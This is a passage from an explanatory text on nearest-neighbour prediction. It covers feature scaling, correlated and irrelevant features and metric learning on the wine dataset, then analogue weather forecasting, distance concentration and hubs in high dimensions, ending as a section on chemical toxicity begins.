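The last three look fairly close. We can test whether the remaining differences matter by using two other wines from the file as queries, with k = 3 and proline and hue as the only features. Wine 144 (proline 855, hue 0.65) belongs to the third variety, and wine 20 (proline 780, hue 1.09) belongs to the first.

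| Scaling | Neighbours of wine 144, with variety | Neighbours of wine 20, with variety |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 19 (first), 24 (first), 176 (third) | 141 (third), 21 (first), 40 (first) |
| Standard scores | 157, 176, 145 (all third) | 78 (second), 25 (first), 24 (first) |
| Min-max | 157, 176, 145 (all third) | 78 (second), 25 (first), 21 (first) |
| Ranks | 157, 176, 145 (all third) | 24 (first), 78 (second), 36 (first) |

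Scaling corrects the prediction for wine 144. In raw units, its two nearest wines have proline values within 10 of its own, but their hues are 0.96 and 1.12 while its hue is 0.65, and the vote gives the wrong variety. With any of the three scalings, the vote is unanimous and correct.

Wine 20 is more awkward for anyone who wants to use neighbours as reasons. All four rows correctly predict the first variety by two votes to one, but no two rows contain the same three wines. The four explanations therefore cannot be distinguished by their accuracy on this wine.

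### Outliers

Wine 115 has a hue of 1.71, well above the next highest value, 1.45. Without it, the range of hue would shrink from 1.23 to 0.97, and under min-max scaling every squared difference in hue would grow by 61 per cent. Wine 24 would then replace wine 21 as the third neighbour of wine 20, changing the explanation of its prediction. Wine 115 is far from all of these wines and affects them only because its hue sets the top of the scale.

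Standard scores depend less on a single wine. Removing wine 115 lowers the standard deviation of hue by about 3 per cent, and wine 20 keeps the same neighbours. Ranks would be the same whether wine 115's hue were 1.71 or 17.1, since it would be the highest either way. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between values. The two wines with the most proline, at 1,680 and 1,547, are one rank apart, and so are two wines in the upper middle of the ranking, at 886 and 885.

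Hennig describes a further difficulty. An extreme value inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among all the ordinary cases. One can avoid that by dividing by the median distance from the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. But the extreme value itself is then still far out, and for any pair that includes that case it may swamp the other features. Hennig's own proposal, the boxplot transformation, scales the middle half of the values in the usual way and, where a feature has outliers, pulls them in until the most extreme one sits at a fixed limit. He tested it in simulations with two classes of 50 cases and 2,000 features. It did well there, and so did adding up absolute differences instead of squares, which gives large differences less weight. (For wines 60 and 124 in standard scores, that change would reduce hue's share from 84 to 70 per cent.)

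### Mixing categories with numbers

All 13 wine measurements are numbers. If the file also recorded whether each bottle had a cork or a screw cap, we would usually code one as 0 and the other as 1. The amount this difference added to the distance between two wines would then depend on the scaling in ways unrelated to the wines themselves.

Under min-max scaling, a mismatch between a bottle with a cork and one without adds 1 to d², compared with the 0.21 that proline and hue together add for wines 60 and 124. The mismatch adds so much because it always spans the whole range, which few numerical differences do. Under standard scores it adds 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of bottles with a cork. That is 4 if half the bottles have one and about 21 if only one in twenty does, so a mismatch adds more when one category is rarer. Under ranks a mismatch always counts as a difference of half the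 number of wines, here 89 places, whatever the shares.

Numbering also distorts distances when there are three or more categories, because coding them 1, 2 and 3 puts the first farther from the third than from the second. Analysts therefore tend to give each category its own column of zeros and ones, but then a mismatch appears in two columns and counts twice. No setting is neutral, so someone has to choose how many units of hue a screw cap should count as, either by judgement or by cross-validation.

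### Accuracy with and without scaling

The best recent comparison is in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, by Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025). They tried 12 scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 data sets, including the wines, and left each algorithm on its default settings. They stored 70 per cent of the wines as past cases and used the other 54 as queries. With all 13 features, k-NN classified 74.07 per cent of the queries (40 wines) correctly in raw units and 96.30 per cent (52 wines) in standard scores. Each wine accounts for almost two percentage points, so small gaps between scaling methods on this file mean little, but a gap of 12 wines is unlikely to be due to chance.

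An older figure agrees with the higher of the two. mldata's *Wine recognition data* (2007) reproduces the notes that accompany the file, which report 96.1 per cent accuracy for a single nearest neighbour on standardised data, predicting each wine from the other 177. The notes give no result for raw units, but they advise standardising for methods that are sensitive to scale. In Bristol Training's exercise *Feature scaling*, k-NN reached 86.7 per cent accuracy using only standardised alcohol and proline.

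The example many programmers see first is *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn. It maps the regions that k-NN, with k = 20, assigns to each variety using proline and hue, and the maps before and after scaling look very different. The page also reports accuracies of 35.19 and 96.30 per cent, but these are for logistic regression applied after compressing the 13 features into two, not for k-NN.

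Scaling can make k-NN's predictions better or worse. Pinheiro and colleagues found that standard scores raised its accuracy on measurements of dry beans from 71 to 92 per cent. On abalone, a regression task, the share of variation that k-NN explained fell from 0.516 to 0.466. For the strength of concrete, the effect depended on the scaling method. The share explained was 0.677 in raw units, 0.671 with standard scores, and 0.745 after dividing by the spread of the middle half of the values. In *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance*, de Amorim (2022) compared five scalings on 82 data sets with 20 classification algorithms and found that a poor choice can be worse than not scaling at all.

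One reason is that a large spread can be informative. The first wine variety averages 1,116 on proline and the other two 520 and 630, so much of proline's standard deviation of 315 comes from the differences between varieties that the program uses to tell them apart. Within a variety the standard deviation is only about 172. Standard scores therefore give proline less weight because it separates the varieties. Hennig suggests dividing by the spread within classes where the classes are known, as they are for past cases. For wines 60 and 124 this lowers hue's share from 84 to 77 per cent. He adds that in some engineering data the features with little variation are mostly noise, so equalising the variances would lose useful information.

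When the goal is prediction, the analyst can choose the scaling by cross-validation, along with k. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that the scales must be computed from the past cases alone. Studies that scale the whole dataset before splitting it let information about the test cases leak into the model, so their accuracies are too high.

### Two measurements of nearly the same thing

Scaling deals with features one at a time, so it cannot correct for overlap between them. Flavanoids are a type of phenol, and a wine with more flavanoids usually has more total phenols as well. Codefinity, in a programming exercise on the wine data, gives the correlation between the two columns as 0.86. (Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when two features have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.)

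If the laboratory had entered flavanoids twice under two names, every difference in flavanoids would count twice. Flavanoids would then influence the choice of neighbours more than anyone intended, and a reader could not tell why from the list of features. Total phenols and flavanoids are fairly close to being such a duplicate. In standard scores, each of the 13 features supplies one thirteenth of the average squared distance, so these two together supply about 15 per cent, though they largely measure a single property.

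The classic remedy is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If two wines differ by a standard deviations in total phenols and by b in flavanoids, it is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

When r is 0, d² is a² + b². At the measured correlation of 0.86, the denominator is 0.2604, and d² depends strongly on whether the two differences have the same sign. If one wine is one standard deviation higher than the other on both features, then a = b = 1 and d² = (1 − 1.72 + 1)/0.2604 = 1.08. If it is one standard deviation higher in total phenols but one lower in flavanoids, then b = −1 and d² = (1 + 1.72 + 1)/0.2604 = 14.29. The ordinary squared distance is 2 in both cases.

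Rearranging the formula explains the gap:

d² = (a + b)²/[2(1 + r)] + (a − b)²/[2(1 − r)]

Total phenols and flavanoids usually move together, so their sum varies a lot from wine to wine and their difference varies little. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to standardising the sum and the difference instead of the original two features. As r approaches 1, d² for a wine one standard deviation higher than another on both features tends to 1, so the shared property counts once, while any disagreement between the two features counts very heavily. A negative correlation reverses the pattern. Hue and colour intensity correlate at −0.52 according to Codefinity, so d² would be 4.17 for a wine one standard deviation higher on both, and 1.32 for a wine one higher on the first and one lower on the second.

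For all 13 features, the program uses the whole table of variances and correlations, which it has to estimate from the past cases. This is feasible with 178 wines. But Hennig cites a proof that once the number of features is at least the number of cases minus one, every case is at exactly the same Mahalanobis distance from every other, so no case is nearer than another.

### When the double count should stay

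The overlap between two features sometimes predicts the outcome, but correcting for it treats it as an accident of what somebody chose to measure. The average wine of the first variety is 1.86 standard deviations above the average wine of the third in total phenols, and 2.20 above it in flavanoids. The ordinary squared distance between the two averages on these features is 8.3. The Mahalanobis distance cuts it to 4.9, because both differences are in the same direction. It also raises the d² of the odd pair in the last example from 2 to 14.3. These changes make the distance less useful for telling the two varieties apart.

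Repeated measurement is the clearest case. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure twice, the two readings are highly correlated, and the difference between them is mostly measurement error. A Mahalanobis distance would give that error more weight than the blood pressure. It is better to average the two readings, or to keep both if blood pressure deserves the extra weight. A less drastic way to remove a double count is to drop one feature of the pair or halve the weight of each. This ignores the finer structure that the Mahalanobis distance takes into account, but d² remains a plain sum of one term per feature.

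### Features that have nothing to do with the outcome

k-NN has no step in which it learns that a feature is useless. Suppose the file included a random serial number for each wine. After standardising, the squared difference between two wines on that column would average 2, exactly as for every genuine feature. Wine 144 and wine 19, which belong to different varieties, differ by only 1.84 on proline and hue together, so the serial number could easily push a good neighbour out and bring a bad one in.

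Ten such columns would add about 20 to the average squared distance, on top of 26 from the 13 real measurements. Every pair gaining exactly 20 would do no harm, since the order of the neighbours would stay the same. The damage comes from the variation. If the irrelevant values follow a bell curve, the amount added varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 9, and that is enough to reshuffle the list. (Adding many features also leads to distance concentration, where the nearest and farthest cases become almost equally distant.)

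Scaling can make this worse. In raw units, a useless feature with small values barely affects the distances, but standardising gives it as much weight as the others. The scikit-learn documentation warns of this and says that scaling helps with the wines because all 13 measurements should be predictive. The same problem may explain why k-NN did worse on abalone after scaling, though the published scores are not enough to confirm it.

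An irrelevant feature, such as a serial number, can make the explanation worse as well as the prediction, because the list of neighbours looks just as convincing when that feature helped to choose it. The terms of d² can be used to check for this. If a feature that no expert would consider accounts for a large part of the distance between the query and the cases that narrowly missed the list, it probably should not be included.

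### Learning the distance from the outcomes

So far the analyst has set the scale from the features alone. *Metric learning* uses the outcomes of the past cases to fit a distance that places cases with the same outcome close together. It is hard to search for the best distance by counting how often k-NN classifies the past cases correctly, because most small changes in the distance leave the count unchanged. The count can change only when two cases swap places in a list of neighbours, and then it jumps, so an optimisation program has no slope to follow.

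*Neighbourhood components analysis*, which Jacob Goldberger, Sam Roweis, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton developed in 2004, replaces the fixed neighbours with a lottery. Each wine i draws one other wine j at random and takes over its variety. Nearer wines have better odds:

pᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) ÷ (the sum of exp(−dᵢₘ²) over every other wine m)

The chance that wine i is assigned the right variety is the sum of pᵢⱼ over the other wines of its variety. The program adjusts the distance to maximise the total of these chances over all past cases. Because every chance changes smoothly with the distance, the program can always work out which small adjustment would help.

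Suppose the file holds only wine 144 and four others: 157 and 176, of the same variety, and 19 and 24, of the first. With standard scores for proline and hue, wine 144 draws the right variety with probability 0.92. Halving all differences in hue lowers the probability to 0.67, and doubling them instead raises it to more than 0.999, so for this wine the method would stretch the hue axis. Other wines would favour different scalings, since hue barely separates the first two varieties, and the fitted distance is a compromise among all of them. Stretching every axis at once concentrates the probability on the nearest wines, so the method also adjusts, in effect, how many neighbours matter.

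*Large-margin nearest neighbour*, which Kilian Weinberger, John Blitzer and Lawrence Saul published soon afterwards, keeps definite neighbours. Before the fitting starts, each past case gets k *target neighbours* with the same outcome. An *impostor* is a case with a different outcome that comes too close. The program minimises

(the sum of d² to all target neighbours) + c × (the sum of all penalties)

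where c is a constant that the analyst picks, usually by cross-validation. There is one penalty for each combination of a case, one of its targets and a case with another outcome. It equals 1 + d²(target) − d²(impostor), or zero if that is negative. A case of another variety must therefore be farther away than each target by at least 1 in squared distance.

With wines 157 and 176 as the targets of wine 144, standard scores give no penalty, since wine 19 is at 1.84 and both targets are within 0.06. Shrinking hue by half brings wine 19 to 0.46 and gives each target a penalty of about 0.55. The problem has no false optima for the program to get stuck in, whereas neighbourhood components analysis can get stuck. However, the targets are usually the nearest cases with the same outcome under the ordinary distance, so the analyst's original scaling still influences the result.

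Both methods can shrink the weight of a serial number to almost nothing, and both can leave correlated measurements double-counted if that helps to separate the varieties. The fixed recipes could not make these decisions. But both methods aim only at agreement on the outcome and have no information about which wines a winemaker would call similar. The fitting also pulled past cases with the same outcome together, so a unanimous set of neighbours is weaker evidence than it appears, at least for the cases used in the fitting. The analyst needs new cases to find out how often unanimous neighbours are right.

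### What remains readable

How much of this a person can follow depends on what the program can fit. If it fits one weight per feature (a *diagonal* metric), the wines need 13 weights. The analyst can print them, and a winemaker can object that magnesium counts for too much. The distance still splits into one term per feature, so a person can see which features make wine 157 closer to wine 144 than wine 19 is.

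A *full* metric also has a weight for every pair of features, which makes 91 numbers in all. That is a lot to estimate from 178 wines, and the fit may follow accidents of the sample. It also spoils the split. The Mahalanobis distance is a metric of this kind, although it ignores the outcomes. For the wine that was one standard deviation higher in both total phenols and flavanoids, the parts of d² were

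3.840 (total phenols) + 3.840 (flavanoids) − 6.605 (the pair) = 1.075

The largest part belongs to neither feature. Dividing it equally between the two would be only a convention, and would give each feature about 0.54, compared with 1 under the ordinary distance. Reporting the distance in terms of the new axes is possible with two features, where the axes are their sum and difference. With 13 features, however, each new axis mixes up to 13 measurements, and a winemaker cannot assess a reason such as "these wines are alike on axis 4". Distances that deep networks learn are even harder to interpret, because they need not be weighted sums of the original features.

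With a full metric, the vote is as exact as before, but readers can no longer check why those three wines were the nearest. If a diagonal metric predicts about as well in cross-validation, it is the better choice wherever somebody will have to defend the list of neighbours.

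## Weather forecasts from past weather: what happens when features are many

The wine file has 13 features for each case, but a weather map has thousands, and with that many a query may have no close neighbour, however well the features are scaled. *Analogue forecasting* is nearest-neighbour prediction applied to the weather. The forecaster searches the archive for a past day that resembles today, called the *analogue*, and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then. *An exploratory study of the possibilities of analog postprocessing* (Wolters, 2009) describes how forecasters first did this by sorting days into types of large-scale circulation. As computers got faster and archives longer, programs began to search for analogues numerically.

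The explanation for such a forecast is easy to follow: today looks like a certain day in February 1987, and it snowed the day after. But it is hard to find a past day that closely resembles today.

### Five years of maps without a good match

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used analogues, past days with similar weather, to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The small difference between two similar days acts like an error in measuring today's weather, and the archive shows how fast that difference grew. Lorenz had two maps a day for five years, or roughly 3,650 maps. Each gave the heights at which the air pressure falls to 200, 500 and 850 millibars at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, so it contained about 3,000 numbers. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, quote him as finding "numerous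 mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". According to the *WISE documentation* (2017) from the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), Lorenz estimated that finding good ones would take 140 years of data.

In 1994 Huug van den Dool arrived at a far longer wait. He calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two maps that agree to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. (The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.)

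Platzer and colleagues restate his calculation, which is short. Neighbouring points on a weather map rise and fall together, so the map varies in far fewer than 3,000 independent directions. Call their number N. In any one direction, two maps picked at random agree within the tolerance with probability α, so they agree in all N directions with probability αᴺ. If the archive holds L independent maps, the chance that none of them matches today's is (1 − αᴺ)ᴸ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one match, this has to fall to 0.05, which requires

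L = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − αᴺ) ≈ 3 ÷ αᴺ

Suppose that two maps count as agreeing in one direction if they are within 0.18 standard deviations of each other. If the values follow a bell curve, α is then about 0.1. (This tolerance and the values of N below are round numbers for illustration, not van den Dool's own.)

| Independent directions | Maps needed for a 95% chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 30 |
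| 3 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Lorenz's archive would have been long enough for about three directions, and even that is an overestimate, because maps made twelve hours apart are not independent. With 30 directions, the required archive is of the same order of magnitude as van den Dool's estimate, apart from the factor of a hundred or so that converts maps to years.

The wait for a good match depends very strongly on the tolerance. With 30 directions, doubling the tolerance shortens the wait by a factor of almost a billion. The gap between 140 years and 10³⁰ years therefore probably comes more from what each author counted as a good match than from any disagreement about the atmosphere.

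These figures are also averages. Platzer and colleagues cite Nicolis (1998), who found that the waiting time varies widely around its mean and that some states need a much longer archive than others. An archive can therefore contain good matches for one day's weather and none for the next day's.

### Neighbourhoods that cover most of the range

The same thing happens with any kind of data. If past cases are spread evenly over a cube in which every feature runs from 0 to 1, we can draw a smaller cube around the query that is just large enough to hold 1 per cent of them. With two features, the smaller cube has sides of 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Its sides grow to 0.63 with ten features, since 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, and to 0.955 with 100 features.

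This would be a serious problem for the estate agent. If floor areas on file run from 40 to 140 square metres and the agent records ten unrelated features, the "most similar" 1 per cent of sales would cover a band 63 square metres wide. With 100 features, the band would be over 95 square metres wide, which is nearly the full range. We would no longer call these flats comparable, even though the program has found them correctly.

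With many dimensions, collecting more past cases brings the best matches closer only very slowly. Platzer and colleagues show that the distance to the k-th best match shrinks roughly as (k/L)^(1/d), where L is the number of past cases and d is the number of dimensions. Halving that distance takes four times as many cases in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

### The nearest case is barely nearer than the rest

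Even when all past cases are far away, the nearest could still be useful if the others were much farther away. With many independent features, however, the distances differ little relative to their size. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives the standard derivation. The squared distance is a sum of terms, one per feature. If these terms are independent and alike, the sum grows in proportion to the number of features m, while its random variation grows only with √m. The typical distance therefore grows with √m, while the variation around it stays about the same size.

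For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical distance is √(m/6), and the distances from one query vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.22. For a file of 1,000 past cases, approximating the distances by a bell curve gives these figures:

| Features | Nearest case | Typical case | Farthest case | Farthest ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 1.12 |
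| 10,000 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 41.5 | 1.04 |

With only two features, the nearest of 1,000 cases would usually be about 0.02 away and a typical one about 0.5.

This is *distance concentration*. Kevin Beyer and three colleagues proved the best-known theorem about it in 1999, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* It depends on a quantity called the *relative variance*:

relative variance = (variance of the distance) ÷ (mean distance)²

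If the relative variance tends to zero as features are added, the farthest case ends up almost as close as the nearest. More exactly, for any margin, such as 1 per cent, the probability that the farthest case is at most that much farther away than the nearest tends to 1. Beyer and colleagues called such a search *unstable*. Ten years later, Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán proved a converse, that the search is stable if the relative variance does not tend to zero and the file is large enough. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2026) states both results. Together they mean that adding features does harm only if the variation in distances tends to zero relative to their size.

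For the evenly spread features in the table, the relative variance is about 0.35/m, so it tends to zero as m grows. But both theorems describe a limit, so an analyst with a particular file of 40 features has to measure whether its distances are already too similar to separate near cases from far ones.

### What happens to the explanation

A k-NN program will still present its neighbours as the most similar cases on file, and this will still be true, but it may not mean much. Platzer and colleagues' formula for the average distance to each match shows how little separates them. The second-best match is farther away than the best by a fraction 1/d, on average:

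| Dimensions | Second-best match, compared with the best | 40th-best match, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% farther | 7.1 times as far |
| 10 | 10% farther | 1.5 times as far |
| 30 | 3% farther | 1.15 times as far |
| 100 | 1% farther | 1.04 times as far |

With two dimensions, there is a proper answer to why the program chose one case over the next. With 100, the nearest case is only 1 per cent closer than the next, and if k is 3, the choice of three cases to show from the best 40 is close to arbitrary. Weighting by inverse distance does not help, since the best match would get only 1.04 times the weight of the 40th.

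When the closest case leads only narrowly, a small change in the query can also displace it. Lopez Fune notes that, for similarity scores, the second case can overtake the first if the change shifts their scores by amounts that differ by more than the gap between them. Rounding a measurement or reading an instrument a minute later can be enough. The prediction may well stay about the same, because averaging over 40 roughly equivalent cases gives a steady result. Platzer and colleagues note that analogue forecasters now commonly use a few tens of matches, and that a large k adds little distance when there are many dimensions. But a person who got a different precedent after each rounding would have good reason to doubt that the first one explained the prediction.

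The more neighbours an explanation cites, the fewer features it can use if those neighbours must all lie within a fixed distance of the query. Platzer and colleagues calculate that if a file of L cases can supply one such neighbour in d dimensions, it can supply K of them only in about (1 − log K ÷ log L) × d dimensions. For example, a file of 10,000 cases that can supply one neighbour in ten dimensions can supply thirty only in about six.

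### Cases that are everybody's neighbour

Having many features also causes some past cases, called *hubs*, to appear in the neighbour lists of unusually many queries, and others, called *antihubs*, to appear in none.

When data have many features and each follows a bell curve, two random cases lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre of the data. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between them is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. Suppose a query is 10 units from the centre and two past cases are at 9.5 and 10.5 units. Their distances from the query are about √(100 + 90.25) = 13.8 and √(100 + 110.25) = 14.5. The first case is nearer only because it is slightly more central, and for the same reason it would be nearer than the second to almost any other query.

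In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) measured how common this is in real image data. They embedded four image collections, including bedrooms and faces, with four different networks and listed each image's five nearest neighbours. Each list has five places, so an image appears in five lists on average. Without hubs, the most frequently listed 1 per cent of images would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1 per cent of images would never appear.

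| Measured on the five-neighbour lists | Least affected combination | Most affected combination |
|---|---|---|
| Images that are nobody's neighbour | 10% | 31% |
| Appearances of the top 1%, relative to the average | 4.4 times | 16.6 times |

The worst combination was bedroom images in the embeddings of VGG16, an older network, where images in the top 1 per cent appeared in 83 lists on average. Music recordings in an audio network's embeddings also had hubs, though fewer.

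Hubs damage explanations, but a doctor who consults the program only once won't notice, because the past patient it shows will look plausible. Over fifty consultations, the same patient would keep appearing as the precedent for people with little in common. If that patient's recorded outcome is wrong, the error affects all of those predictions. Antihubs influence none of the predictions made for the stored cases, so up to a third of the program's evidence in effect goes unused.

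Deleting the hubs doesn't solve the problem, because the next most central cases take their place. Collecting more data doesn't solve it either. Salvy and colleagues point out that hubs vanish if the cases are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, even in many dimensions, because the surface has no centre or edge. Like earlier research, they attribute hubs to *density gradients*. The nearest neighbours of a case in a thinly populated region tend to lie in the direction where cases are more crowded.

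One remedy is to correct distances for crowding. The program calculates μ, the average distance from each past case to its own neighbours, and divides the distance between two cases by the square root of the product of their μ values. Suppose a hub is 4.0 from the query and has μ = 2, and an ordinary case is 4.4 from the query and has μ = 3. The query's own μ affects both equally, so we can leave it out. The hub scores 4.0/√2 = 2.83 and the ordinary case 4.4/√3 = 2.54, so the ordinary case is now nearer. When Salvy and colleagues repeated the correction until all the μ values were almost equal, the share of images that were not a neighbour of any other image fell from 20 per cent on average to practically zero. Such corrections usually also make k-NN classification more accurate. However, explaining why a case was chosen now involves how crowded its surroundings are, which is harder to explain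 than a plain distance.

### Many columns, few directions

k-NN is useful on photographs and text, though it would not be if their features were independent and random. The usual explanation is that real features depend on one another, so the data vary in far fewer directions than there are features.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that a file has 100 columns, all copies of a single measurement. Every distance is then ten times what it would be with one column. For evenly spread values, the relative variance of the distances stays at 0.5 however many copies there are. The distances do not concentrate because the file has an *intrinsic dimension* of 1.

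A practical way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count neighbours. If the data vary in d directions, doubling the radius around a query multiplies the number of cases inside it by about 2ᵈ. If 10 cases lie within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, the estimate of d is about 3, since 80/10 = 2³. The estimate can differ between queries, which is one reason why only some have good neighbours. It also need not be a whole number. Platzer and colleagues give a dimension of about 2.06 for Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model of convection.

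Readers should therefore keep intrinsic dimension in mind when using the tables above. A file with 1,000 columns that vary in only five directions behaves much like one with five features. According to Salvy and colleagues, hubs also increase with the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of columns, so compressing the data into fewer columns reduces hubs only if it throws information away.

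The reply is correct, but a given file's intrinsic dimension may still be too high. Van den Dool's calculation counted independent directions instead of grid points and still gave 10³⁰ years.

### Stable and unstable retrieval

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how serious these problems are for modern systems that search among embeddings. Lopez Fune found that as dimensions are added, the contrast between near and far cases fades, lists of neighbours become unstable and hubs appear. Lakshman and colleagues sought to explain why such systems work well in practice and proved conditions under which the search remains stable.

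The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Lopez Fune generated 500 artificial points at a time, with between 2 and 10,000 dimensions, from distributions such as the bell curve. He deliberately used artificial data to isolate the effect of the number of dimensions from any structure in real text, but this also means that the relative variance has to tend to zero for most of these distributions. Lakshman and colleagues tested their conditions on both real and artificial embeddings, so their evidence is more relevant to a system that searches actual documents.

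Lakshman and colleagues use a notion of stability that is weaker than what an explanation needs. They count a search as unstable only if the *farthest* case is almost as close as the nearest. One of their theorems concerns searches with a filter, such as a shop's search for similar products that also ship free. A program can enforce the filter by adding a penalty to the distance of every product that fails it. They proved that a large enough penalty makes the search stable, even if it was unstable without the filter, because the penalty moves the failing products far away. The distances among the products that do ship free can be as concentrated as before, so the top result may be barely more similar to what the customer searched for than the tenth.

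Their results also cover systems that represent a document by several embeddings, perhaps one per word, and need a single distance between two such sets. Averaging the distances over all pairs can destroy stability, because it mixes close matches with irrelevant ones. Adding up the distances from each part of the query to its closest match preserves stability, under some further conditions. The second method also gives a better explanation, since the program can show which part of the document matched which part of the query.

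### Forecasting one place at a time

In 1989 van den Dool dealt with the problem by matching maps only within about 900 kilometres of the place he wanted to forecast. He usually found several good analogues for forecasts 12 hours ahead. The spread of outcomes after these analogues was also a very good guide to how accurate the forecast would be, so it is a useful part of the explanation.

Another approach is to combine many past cases instead of looking for a single good match. In the *constructed analogue* method, a program searches for a weighted combination of past states that reproduces the present one. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a version that uses sea surface temperatures. It reduces the world's oceans to five leading patterns of variation, each measured over four successive three-month periods, so it has to match only 20 numbers. But the weights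 can be negative, so the forecast is no longer an average of what happened before, and a reason such as "0.3 times 1983 minus 0.1 times 1991" is hard for a reader to interpret.

Neither approach could match physical models, which compute the weather from the laws of physics, for forecasts several days ahead. By Wolters's account, physical models overtook analogues in the 1970s. Forecasters have since used analogues to correct a physical model's output for one place. In this use, the query is the model's forecast for tomorrow, the past cases are similar situations from the archive, and the outcomes are what the local weather station recorded.

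The best-known version is the *analogue ensemble*, which Luca Delle Monache and colleagues introduced in 2013. The program compares tomorrow's forecast with the same model's past forecasts for the same place and the same number of hours ahead. It uses only a few variables, such as wind speed, wind direction, temperature and pressure, and compares each at the target time and at the time steps just before and after it:

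distance = the sum, over the variables, of (w ÷ s) × √(sum of squared differences at the three times)

Here w is the variable's weight and s is its standard deviation. Suppose the model predicts a wind of 9 metres per second. In the three most similar past forecasts it also predicted about 9, but the station measured 6.8, 7.5 and 7.0. The corrected forecast is their average, 7.1. A sailor can use the explanation that the wind here was about 7 the three times the model's forecast was most like this one.

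Similar past forecasts are easy to find when only a few variables have to match. Suppose a past forecast counts as similar if every variable is within about one standard deviation of its current value. Two random forecasts agree that closely on one variable about half the time. With four independent variables, one past forecast in 16 will match, so 400 days of forecasts contain about 25 matches. With 30 independent variables and the same loose tolerance, only about one in a billion will match.

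Delle Monache and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of wind speed and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations in the United States, using only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts. Its probabilities were at least as good as those from two established statistical corrections, one of which required the weather service to run its model 21 times. The method does well largely because the physical model predicts how the large-scale weather develops, so the analogues only have to account for the model's typical errors at one station.

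The same approach can predict things that the physical model does not compute. Wolters applied it to visibility at De Bilt in the Netherlands, taking the share of analogues with fog as the probability of fog. AtmoSwing's *Some analog methods* describes a family of methods that forecast rainfall by finding past days with similar pressure maps and using the rain that fell on those days as the range of possible outcomes. Weiming Hu, Guido Cervone, Delle Monache and colleagues have since replaced the weighted sum with a distance that a neural network learns from past forecasts. This lets the method use many more variables but makes the choice of analogues harder to explain.

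### What the missing features can hide

Dropping features makes it easier to find close matches, but the matches are close only in the features that remain. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article about forecasting El Niño on the US government's climate.gov site, warns that the criteria for choosing analogues always ignore some relevant information. The outcomes of the six analogues in its example differ widely, and a more sophisticated way of choosing them would not have reduced the differences much. Even if the criteria were complete, the outcomes could still differ, because tiny differences between two cases often grow quickly in a fluid such as the atmosphere or the ocean.

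Thompson, in *Circulation analogues cannot identify changes in rainfall extremes*, warns of a related problem in studies of climate change. Researchers often compare recent days with older ones that had a similar circulation, to see whether the same kind of weather now brings more rain. But extreme rain also depends on other processes, so two days with matching pressure maps may differ in something that affects rainfall more than pressure does.

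Using fewer features is therefore not always better. AtmoSwing reports that, for the upper Rhône in Switzerland, a method using pressure-level heights at four combinations of altitude and time outperformed one using two, after an automatic search had picked the combinations. An analyst can choose the number of features by cross-validation. Naming the important features that the distance leaves out also helps the explanation, because readers cannot identify them from a list of close matches.

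### Checks that anyone with the file can run

A few simple calculations show whether a particular set of neighbours deserves to serve as a reason.

Dividing the distance to the nearest past case by the median distance to all past cases shows how close the nearest case is relative to a typical one. In the artificial examples above, this ratio is about 0.03 with two features, 0.82 with 100 and 0.98 with 10,000. There is no universal threshold, but the ratio can be compared with that of a copy of the file in which each column has been shuffled separately. Shuffling keeps every feature's values but breaks the links between features. If the real file's ratio is no lower than the shuffled copy's, its features have no helpful structure and its intrinsic dimension is about as high as the number of columns allows.

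A forecaster can test whether the nearest neighbours are stable by changing the query slightly and searching again. The changes should be as large as the measurement errors, for example 0.2 degrees for a thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees. After a hundred such searches, the forecaster can calculate how many of the original neighbours remain on average. If four of five usually stay, the program can reasonably present them as the precedents. If only one or two stay but the prediction hardly moves, it would be more honest to describe the whole group of similar cases and the range of their outcomes than to single out one case.

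Hubs can be found by listing the k nearest neighbours of every past case, leaving out the case itself, and counting how often each case appears. The average count is always k, so the informative figures are the share of cases that never appear and the count for the top 1 per cent. For data without hubs and k = 5, Salvy and colleagues give a share of under 1 per cent and a top count slightly more than twice the average. These values are a reasonable benchmark for files of several thousand cases. The biggest hubs are worth checking individually, because an error in one of their recorded outcomes will do more harm than an error anywhere else in the file.

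## Chemical safety: toxicity predicted from similar substances

Toxicologists can often find a close match more easily than weather forecasters can, because chemists have made families of molecules that differ by only an atom or two. But two nearly identical molecules can affect the body very differently.

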